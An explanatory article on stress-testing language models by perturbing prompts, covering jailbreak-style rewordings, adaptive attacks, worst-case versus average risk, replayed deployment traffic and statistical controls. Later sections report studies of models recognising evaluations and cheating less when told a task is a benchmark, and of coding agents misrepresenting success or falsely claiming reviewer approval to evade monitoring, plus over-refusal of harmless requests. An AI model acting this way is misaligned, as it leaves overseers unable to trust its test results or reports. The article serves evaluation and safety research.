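# Choosing perturbation families to stress-test language models before deployment

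## What it means to test a model by changing the prompt

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply. Before a company releases one, its staff and outside testers use prompts they have collected or written to check whether the model answers questions correctly and declines the requests it should decline. Prompt perturbation means repeating such a test with altered prompts to learn whether a result holds for the request itself or only for the one wording in the test set. The tester starts from an original request, the base prompt, and makes new versions by adding typos, rewording it, translating it, setting it inside a role or a story, or searching for the wording most likely to make the model fail. A perturbation family is the set of all changes that one kind of rule can produce.

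Testing language systems by changing their input predates chatbots. Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk showed in 2018 that misspellings, natural or artificial, break machine translation systems, and other researchers then built many similar robustness tests. From 2023 on, studies of prompt sensitivity applied this approach to general-purpose models. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the casing, spaces or separators in a prompt could change a model's score substantially, and in 2024 Moran Mizrahi and colleagues called for scoring models on many prompts instead of one. Adversarial testing came from security, where a "red team" plays the attacker against its own organization. Ethan Perez, Deep Ganguli and their colleagues published early red-teaming work on language models in 2022. A year later, Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for strings of text that get a model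 to comply with a harmful request when attached to it. Robustness researchers mostly wanted to measure average performance under ordinary noise, while red teams wanted to know whether any attack could succeed.

### One prompt, many possible answers

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Sending the same prompt twice can therefore produce a refusal the first time and an answer the second.

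In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests were unstable, meaning that the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. When only the seed varied, the share was 5 to 12% at temperature 0 and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Instability also varied by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

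Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and sampling that chain adds another source of randomness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares repeated answers to a prompt alone with repeated answers to the same prompt plus one fixed chain of thought. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models, so whether a model refused depended partly on which chain it had sampled.

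The thing to measure for a single prompt is thus a probability. Prompt risk is the probability that one fixed prompt produces the unwanted behavior when the model samples one answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the name "elicitation probability" for it and define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1]

where x is the prompt, o is an answer drawn from the model's possible answers to x, and B(o) is 1 if that answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The direct way to estimate it is to sample many answers and take the share that fail. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with a risk below 1% but above zero, among them jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals) that the model turns down nearly every time. A tester who sends such a prompt once will almost always record a pass.

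The value of B also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Changing the judge can shift the result by several percentage points. When Larsen had two models judge the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the outcome changed on 32% of requests with one judge and 27% with the other.

The definition of failure matters as much as who applies it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, had their judge decide separately whether a reply refuses and whether it contains harmful content someone could use. On the second question, the judge agreed closely with a human annotator over 185 replies (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A detector that looks for set phrases missed most of the unsafe replies. A reply can also fail to refuse without being harmful.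 Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, found that when ten open models stopped refusing a rewritten request, most of what they produced was off topic and very little of it was harmful. A judge that treats every non-refusal as a failure would count all of those replies as successful attacks.

### Five families, one request

Suppose the base prompt is "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday," and the developer has decided that the model should decline but may offer to help with an honest request for time off.

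A version with typos might read "Wriet me a fake docters note so i can skip work on friday." Only the spelling has changed, so the right response is the same. People typing quickly on their phones write many prompts like this without trying to get around a model's safeguards.

A paraphrase makes the same request in different words. A request for a fake doctor's note, for example, could become "I need a letter from a made-up physician excusing me from my Friday shift." Different users naturally word the same request differently, and a user who has been refused once may reword it and try again. The hard part for the tester is keeping the request the same. "Could you help me with a doctor's note for Friday?" leaves out the word "fake", so a model that helps with it has not failed the test.

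Translation changes all of a prompt's wording but keeps the request the same. If a model declines the original request, it should also decline it in Spanish, Swahili, or a mixture of two languages, and the honest alternative it offers should be just as good. Most people who send such prompts are using the product in their own language, but a few are looking for a language in which the model's safety training is weaker. The judge must also be able to read the language of each prompt and response.

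Persona framing gives the user or the model a role. The user might claim to train human-resources staff to spot forgeries, or might want the note as a prop in a comedy script. Professionals, novelists and people looking for a way around the rules all write prompts like these. If the framing doesn't change the purpose, and the user still gets a note to hand in on Friday, the model should still refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same and a change of form alone moves the model away from refusing. But a framing can also change what is being requested. A prop that no employer could mistake for a real note is arguably a different request with a different right answer, and the developer has to decide this before counting failures. Zhou and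 colleagues had this problem with a similar family, indirect or hypothetical phrasing. Their judge rated the original intent as preserved in only 82% of those versions, compared with 92 to 94% for paraphrases, translations and mixed-language prompts.

To produce an optimized attack, a person or a program tries many versions of a prompt, scores the replies and keeps whatever brings the model closer to complying. The wording can change in any way that helps, and only the goal, a usable forged sick note, stays fixed. In real use, such prompts come from people who intend misuse and either put in the work themselves or copy someone else's results. In a static attack, the tester fixes the prompts in advance, whatever model is under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt in response to the model or its defenses. The amount of searching worth simulating in a test depends on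 how valuable the answer would be to an attacker, and hardly anyone would run a long search for a sick note.

### Correct answers and held refusals

Testers use the same prompt alterations to check whether a model's answers to ordinary questions stay correct and stable, and whether it still refuses harmful requests. They need to score the two separately because a model's score on one can't replace its score on the other.

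When a benchmark has an answer key, testers can measure how changing the prompt affects accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning. Word-level changes such as typos and odd spacing lowered Claude 4.5 Opus's accuracy from 78.6% to 75.4%, while paraphrases left it at 78.5%. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, fell from 74.0% to 68.4% under word-level changes and to 69.0% under paraphrase. Newer models have since replaced both, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

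Romanou and colleagues arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each question, a column for each wording, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. The row averages vary because some questions are harder than others, while variation within a row comes from wording. They treat each answer as fixed, so the analysis leaves out variation from sampling. Wording accounted for roughly half of the total variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. An average over wordings is a natural summary here because a reworded exam question keeps its right answer.

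*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that small, meaning-preserving changes to a prompt can affect whether GPT-4-series models refuse a request, much as earlier work had found for accuracy. A failed refusal can matter more than a wrong answer on an exam question, which lowers a score slightly, because one usable set of dangerous instructions may be the whole harm that the refusal was meant to prevent.

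Models can also over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests such as "What does a doctor's note usually say?" A model that declined everything would have perfectly stable refusals but be useless, so a test of harmful requests needs a matching test of harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues ran 250 harmless prompts through the same rewordings as their harmful ones. Depending on the model, 6 to 18% of the harmless prompts got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) documents small open models that decline a benign request because of a single word in it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports more false refusals on a task involving offensiveness when the prompt did not insist on an answer.

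Two models can refuse harmless prompts equally often but differ in how consistently they treat similar prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts in clusters of close paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. For Mistral, 41% of those refusals conflicted sharply with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% for Qwen. These percentages depend on the researchers' choice of scoring formula and cutoff, and on identifying refusals by looking for set phrases, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

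Developers now publish separate results for how often a model refuses harmless requests and how well it handles harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but handled harmful requests made in a single message slightly worse than other recent Claude models. A combined score could have hidden the weaker result.

### The average and the worst prompt

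A family alone does not fix what a test result means. "Paraphrases of the sick-note request" covers thousands of sentences, some common and some that nobody would ever type. A perturbation distribution is a family together with how often the tester draws each altered version. If version xᵢ has prompt risk p(xᵢ) and makes up a share wᵢ of the draws, then

average-case result = w₁p(x₁) + w₂p(x₂) + … + wₙp(xₙ)

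worst-case risk = the largest of p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)

The average-case result is the failure rate, the share of responses that show the unwanted behavior, averaged over a stated distribution. Worst-case risk is the highest prompt risk that anyone can reach within a stated set of prompts, or with a stated attacker budget. Two models tested on the same 100 equally likely prompts can agree on the first number and be far apart on the second:

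- Model A has a prompt risk of 1% on every prompt. Average 1%, worst prompt 1%.
- Model B has a prompt risk of 0% on 99 prompts and 100% on the last. Average 1%, worst prompt 100%.

One pass through the test, with one answer per prompt, would show exactly one failure for Model B and most likely zero, one or two for Model A. The tester could not tell them apart without going back to the prompt that failed and sampling it again. The weights also matter only to the average. If users send Model B's bad prompt once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, its average falls to 0.01%, and the prompt works just as well as before for anyone who knows it. (Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two numbers further.)

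Zhou and colleagues gave five models 370 harmful requests in five wordings each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a Chinese-English mixture and an indirect framing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the originals. None of the four rewordings had a higher rate, and the average over all five wordings was about 10%. But different requests failed in different wordings, so 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one, even though rewording made the model look safer on average.

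Some of that gap could be sampling noise. To check, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times at temperature 0 to two of the other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found no request that turned unsafe on repetition. For those two models, 9.2% and 6.2% of requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in another, and wording is a much more likely cause than noise. The researchers did not run the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. Larsen did see outcomes change at temperature 0, though in smaller models and with partial answers counted as a separate category.

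OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both kinds of number. One set of tests uses difficult conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic, because the testers chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In another test, adaptive attackers try over several turns to get unsafe help from the model, and OpenAI reports the worst case for each attacker budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A developer could apply a deployment threshold, the measured value above which it holds a model back or adds safeguards, to either figure, but the same percentage would mean something different in each case.

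## Deciding which users and prompts the release decision covers

Whether a developer needs to measure the average or the worst case depends on the failure and who could cause it. If a model invents web search results, it misleads people who asked ordinary questions, and the developer needs to know how many. But working instructions for a nerve agent would almost certainly go to someone who was trying to get them, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance. Testing for these failures requires different prompts, so the developer should decide which users and prompts the release decision covers before anyone collects a test set.

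### From the decision to the prompts

The developer starts by defining the behavior narrowly enough that two judges would usually agree on whether a response shows it. For example, "tells a user to stop taking a prescribed drug without mentioning a doctor" is specific enough to score, while "bad medical advice" is too vague. The specific definition also gives a rough idea of how much harm one failure could do.

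Next, the developer works out who could cause the failure. An ordinary user asks for legitimate help in a normal way. A careless user wants the same help but types in a hurry, leaves out context or approves an agent's actions without reading them. A curious misuser asks for something the model should refuse, tries a few rewordings or a trick from the internet, then gives up. A determined attacker spends hours or money on the problem and may automate it. Some failures have more than one possible cause, and the developer needs a separate test for each. For example, a model with access to email could send a private message to the wrong person because its user was careless or because an attacker made it do so.

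Testers should sample the prompts that the people the release decision covers would send. These are real conversations, in the proportions in which they occur, for ordinary users, and adaptive attacks for a determined attacker.

What the developer should report depends on how the harm occurs. Small harms, such as misquoted sources, add up across users, so the useful figure is how often they happen in use. Other harms fall on a small group, and an average over all users hides them. Suppose a model encourages delusional beliefs in 5 of every 100,000 replies. If one reply in 1,000 goes to someone in a mental health crisis, and all the failures are among those replies, the model fails in 5% of its replies to that group. If a single successful attack is enough to do the damage, the developer should report how much effort it took to break the model.

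| What the developer is deciding | Who could cause the failure | Prompts to sample | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this failure be common enough in normal use to matter? | Ordinary user | Random sample of recent real conversations | Failures per 100,000 replies |
| Does the model serve some users much worse than others? | Ordinary or careless user | Real or altered prompts, with a large enough sample from each group or language | Failure rate in the worst group, beside the average |
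| Do refusals hold against casual attempts to get around them? | Curious misuser | Harmful requests with simple rewordings, role-play and well-known tricks | Share of requests that succeed within a few tries |
| Can a skilled person get seriously dangerous help? | Determined attacker | Adaptive attacks on the whole product, safeguards included | Attempts, time or money needed, or the highest risk reached within a stated budget |
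| Does the new model fail in a way nobody was looking for? | Anyone | Very large random sample, read without a fixed list of failures | New behaviors found, and the lowest rate the search could detect |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes the broadest of these distinctions. It recommends purpose-built tests for rare but severe failures, and samples of real traffic for the range of problems users are likely to meet. Most developers will need several rows of the table and a separate rule for combining them.

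### Replaying old conversations with the new model

A developer about to release a model has no traffic from it yet, but often has plenty from the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the old traffic can stand in for the new. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message to leave what they call a prefix, and had the candidate model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a judge, decided whether the reply showed each unwanted behavior. For each behavior, the share of replies that showed it was the forecast of the new model's failure rate in use. After release, the team ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecast.

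The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviors it tracked, 11 concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and API traffic, so the measured rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

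The team first registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that the company already relied on in launch decisions. The other used each behavior's rate in the previous model as the estimate for the new one.

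The simulation predicted changes in harmful content better than the hard prompts did. Across three releases, the real rate of some type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Part of that gap comes from extremism. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any hard prompt about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change three times, while the real rate moved by factors of 2.5 to 18. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, which is much weaker evidence for the simulation given so few cases.

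The forecast rates also tracked the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of behavior and model. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are far more common than others and the common ones mostly stay common from one model to the next. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. Those rates correlate about as well with GPT-5.2's old rates as with the simulation's forecasts (just under 0.9 in both cases).

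The team's own test, which compared the simulation's forecasts with the previous model's rates, had a similar result. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better where rates had changed most, beating the old rate on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate moved by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation had forecast 198. This is somewhat useful, because a developer mostly needs a forecast to learn which behaviors have changed, but nobody knows in advance which rates will move that much.

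The simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The team estimates that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The main suspected cause was a difference between the replay software and the software that serves real users. OpenAI has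 since fixed this difference.

Agents are harder to replay because what they do depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, another model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the sessions looked real to a model, but it doesn't show that the failure rates are right. For GPT-5.4, at least, the simulated and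 real rates were similar.

### Why hard prompts say little about frequency

The Challenging Prompts came from real users but predicted real use poorly, because OpenAI chose them from past failures. Such a set gives nearly all the weight to prompts that are very rare in practice. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in real use disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violence.

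Converting a hard-prompt score into a real rate would require a separate correction factor for each behavior. GPT-5.4's hard-prompt failure rate was about 1,200 times its real rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content. Williams and colleagues tried this conversion by fitting a separate curve for each behavior to the three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt, the curve gave 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. For harassment and self-harm, the converted scores were closer to the real rates than the simulation's forecasts were.

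The simulation beat the converted scores on 6 of 9 behaviors overall (p = 0.047), down from 8 of 9 before the researchers corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt calculation. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the result as confirmatory.

A set of prompts that made earlier models fail also becomes outdated. Developers have often since fixed those failures, and the set misses any that only the new model has. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the real rate fell by more than a third. Hard prompts are still useful for checking whether a known weakness remains, and for that purpose a developer has no reason to mix in a million ordinary conversations.

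### What a replay cannot rule out

A random sample only contains what is common enough to turn up in it. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

A replay of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments can practically detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which would still mean 500 failures in 100 million messages. Statistical methods can forecast failures somewhat rarer than those a sample shows, but they require assumptions about prompts nobody has seen.

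A failure has to be more common to be discovered than to be counted once it is known. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations after release for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They assumed that their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, so it could reliably detect behaviors as rare as about 3 in 100,000. Their main evidence that searching replayed conversations works before release is that it would have caught calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that behavior was fairly common.

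More replays would lower these floors, but they would still represent attackers poorly. People who attacked the old model wrote their messages in response to its answers, so a replay tests the candidate against a fixed attack aimed at a different model. The candidate also gives only one reply, so nobody follows up on a partial success. The sample may also miss some of the people a developer should worry about, because the study excluded temporary chats and users who refused permission for data use, and someone planning misuse has good reason to choose either option.

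Attacks can also become common suddenly. After someone posts a working jailbreak on a popular forum, the distribution of prompts changes and the forecast is out of date, even though the model is the same. The researchers say that adversarial testing remains necessary for rare and severe failures. Replayed traffic is enough to answer the first and last questions in the table. With enough data from each group, it can also help answer the second, but it gives almost no information about determined attackers.

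### When the model recognizes the test

A tester can sample the right prompts and still get misleading results if the model behaves differently in tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For standard evaluations of coding, mathematics and honesty, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The giveaways were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

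A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for reasoning about how someone might be monitoring or grading it. They found such reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and 62 to 76% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests, which check for behavior such as scheming or gaming a score.

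Newer models seem to do this even more. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The 96% comes from a single test, so it is not a general rate, and considering the possibility may not change what the model does.

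Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long agent tasks in which the model runs into a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with the correct purpose and a wrong one moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

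A small experiment on a newer model found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Adding the line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The author tested only one task and calls the work very tentative. The result may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line mentions what the benchmark measures as well as the fact that the task is from a benchmark.

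Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, these signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much, or in which direction, treating a situation as a test changed the model's behavior. A developer setting a threshold would need that estimate to correct for test recognition. No standard correction is available, because one experiment showed worse behavior in tests and another showed better.

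Developers can still check their own test sets by repeating the detection experiment, which is easy to do. They can mix test prompts with real ones and ask a model to sort them. If the model always identifies a test, that test is weaker evidence about real use. Recognition matters less in tests of what a determined attacker can achieve. An attacker's prompts often look strange too, and a test that elicits dangerous instructions shows that the model can be made to produce them, even if the model recognized the test.

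### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has private conversations to replay, but outside testers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from this data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat-based forecasts of which of two models would do better on a given behavior were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

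*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to check a developer's claim that a rate has halved. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on dishonest behaviors only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for one such behavior, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

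WildChat is weakest where use has changed most since 2024. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. For the six behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors.

Public data lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same prompts, which no developer can do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations, and for those models the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may give some indication of how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's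 overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. They don't know which explanation is right, and under the second, neither ranking would be much use for predicting rare, severe failures. The judge was also an OpenAI model rating OpenAI's competitors. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge came from OpenAI too.

Some public data on agents is now available. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the research organization Transluce's own use. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved its work. These rates describe agents already in use. To forecast the rates for an unreleased agent,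 an outside tester would need access to it and would have to replay the sessions with simulated tools, as OpenAI did with its own.

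## Making results from different perturbations comparable

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of prompts with typos and 9% of prompts with a persona. Personas may be the bigger problem, but the gap could also be due to chance, or appear because the persona prompts started from more dangerous requests, the tester tried more versions of them, or the judge made more mistakes on the replies. Ruling out these other explanations takes a few controls, most of which the tester has to plan before collecting any data.

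### Starting every family from the same base prompts

In a paired design, the tester makes every family's prompts from the same base prompts and compares each altered prompt with its own original. Without pairing, one family may start from harder requests. This is easy to spot by comparing failure rates on the originals. If the model fails on 3% of the originals behind the typo prompts and 8% of those behind the persona prompts, the two sets differed before the tester altered them.

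Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If A and B are the results for one request in two versions, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance in the last term measures how much the two results rise and fall together. A request that fails in its original wording is more likely than others to fail with typos too, so the covariance is usually positive and subtracting it reduces the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models and a test of 164 programming questions, of which a typical model gets about half right. The models' scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis ignores the pairing, but by only 8 if it uses the pairing. Averaging many answers to each question as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The same calculation applies to one model tested on two wordings.

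Pairing helps less when the alteration is drastic, because the result for the original then predicts little about the result for the altered version. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that, in tests of image models, pairing cut the standard error of a measured change by about 40% for mild digital corruption but by less than 10% for the most extreme alterations.

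The tester should count changes in both directions. If typos turn 12 safe results unsafe and 10 unsafe results safe in a test of 200 requests, the failure rate rises by only one percentage point, although 22 results changed.

### Repeating the original prompt

Some of those changes would have happened without any typos. Suppose a model has a prompt risk of 10% on each of 100 requests, and typos make no difference to it. The tester sends each request once as written and once with typos. The chance that exactly one of the two answers is unsafe is

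2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

About 18 requests will therefore seem to be affected by typos. Around nine of them will get a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one with typos, so they will look like failures caused by typos. If the tester runs five such families that have no effect, the highest and lowest failure rates will still typically differ by about 7 points.

The tester can detect this problem by sending the original prompt a second time, because about 18 results will change then too. The tester can't calculate this number from the average failure rate alone. A model that always fails on the same 10 requests and never on the other 90 also has an average of 10%, but none of its results would change on repetition. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this noise but doesn't always remove it, as Larsen's repeated requests showed.

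Repeating a test shows whether a change in wording had any effect, but not whether the effect came from what the tester meant to change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of answers, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. The researchers also reanalyzed an earlier study in which two Llama models gave advice on 100 patient cases. Of 24 combinations of model, question and type of change, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text.

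This control could be too strict, because paraphrasing a medical case may change its meaning and make the baseline too high. The sample of 100 cases is also small. The control can still detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male, the answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases.

A sensible control for a persona is an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The tester needs this control to claim that the persona caused the failures. An unsafe answer still counts as a failure of the model even if any added sentence would have produced it.

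### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to wording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues measure how much wording matters by splitting the variance of their grid of right and wrong answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, and P is the wording. The first term is the variance between questions after averaging each question's results over all its wordings. The second term is the variance in results among wordings of the same question, averaged over the questions. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total variance.

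Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It gets the first question right in all four wordings and the second in two. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The question averages are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The remaining 0.125 comes from differences between wordings of the second question, so the brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two-thirds.

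But a model with a 50% chance of answering the second question correctly in any wording could easily produce the same grid. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe the wording share as an upper bound. Running every cell of the grid several times would allow a third term for variation between repeated answers. The score is also a share of the variance, not a measure of how often wording causes errors, so it can be high for a model that rarely makes mistakes if those mistakes are spread over different questions.

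The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The largest drop from a single kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests, was about 27 points. Adding quotation marks around the text cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 49.4% in prompts that included a few solved examples. Adding a single kind of perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but without reruns we can't tell how many of the closer rankings would have changed anyway. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two widely used exam-style tests, while differences between questions dominated on the other four.

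### Checking that the request survived

These comparisons assume that altering the prompt leaves the task the same. Romanou and colleagues required altered exam questions to keep the same right answer and all the information needed to reach it. They had three human experts and a model judge check the four riskiest kinds of change, which included typos and deleted words. The model found 5 failures in 2,400 altered questions and agreed with the experts on 94% of the cases they labeled. The failures came from damage to essential parts of a question, such as splitting the words in "greater than".

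A refusal test has no answer key, so testers have to check whether each new version still seeks the same harmful help. Versions that don't can push the measured failure rate up or down. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 18% of the indirect versions had lost the original intent. Suppose a model's true failure rate on the other 82% is 10%, and it helpfully answers every prompt that has become harmless. The measured failure rate will be about 8% if the judge rates those answers as safe, and about 26% if the judge counts any help as a failure.

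A perturbation that changes what a prompt asks for tends to change the answers of several models at once, on every repeat, whereas sampling noise changes scattered results. A person should first read the prompts that show this pattern, which can also indicate a mistranslation.

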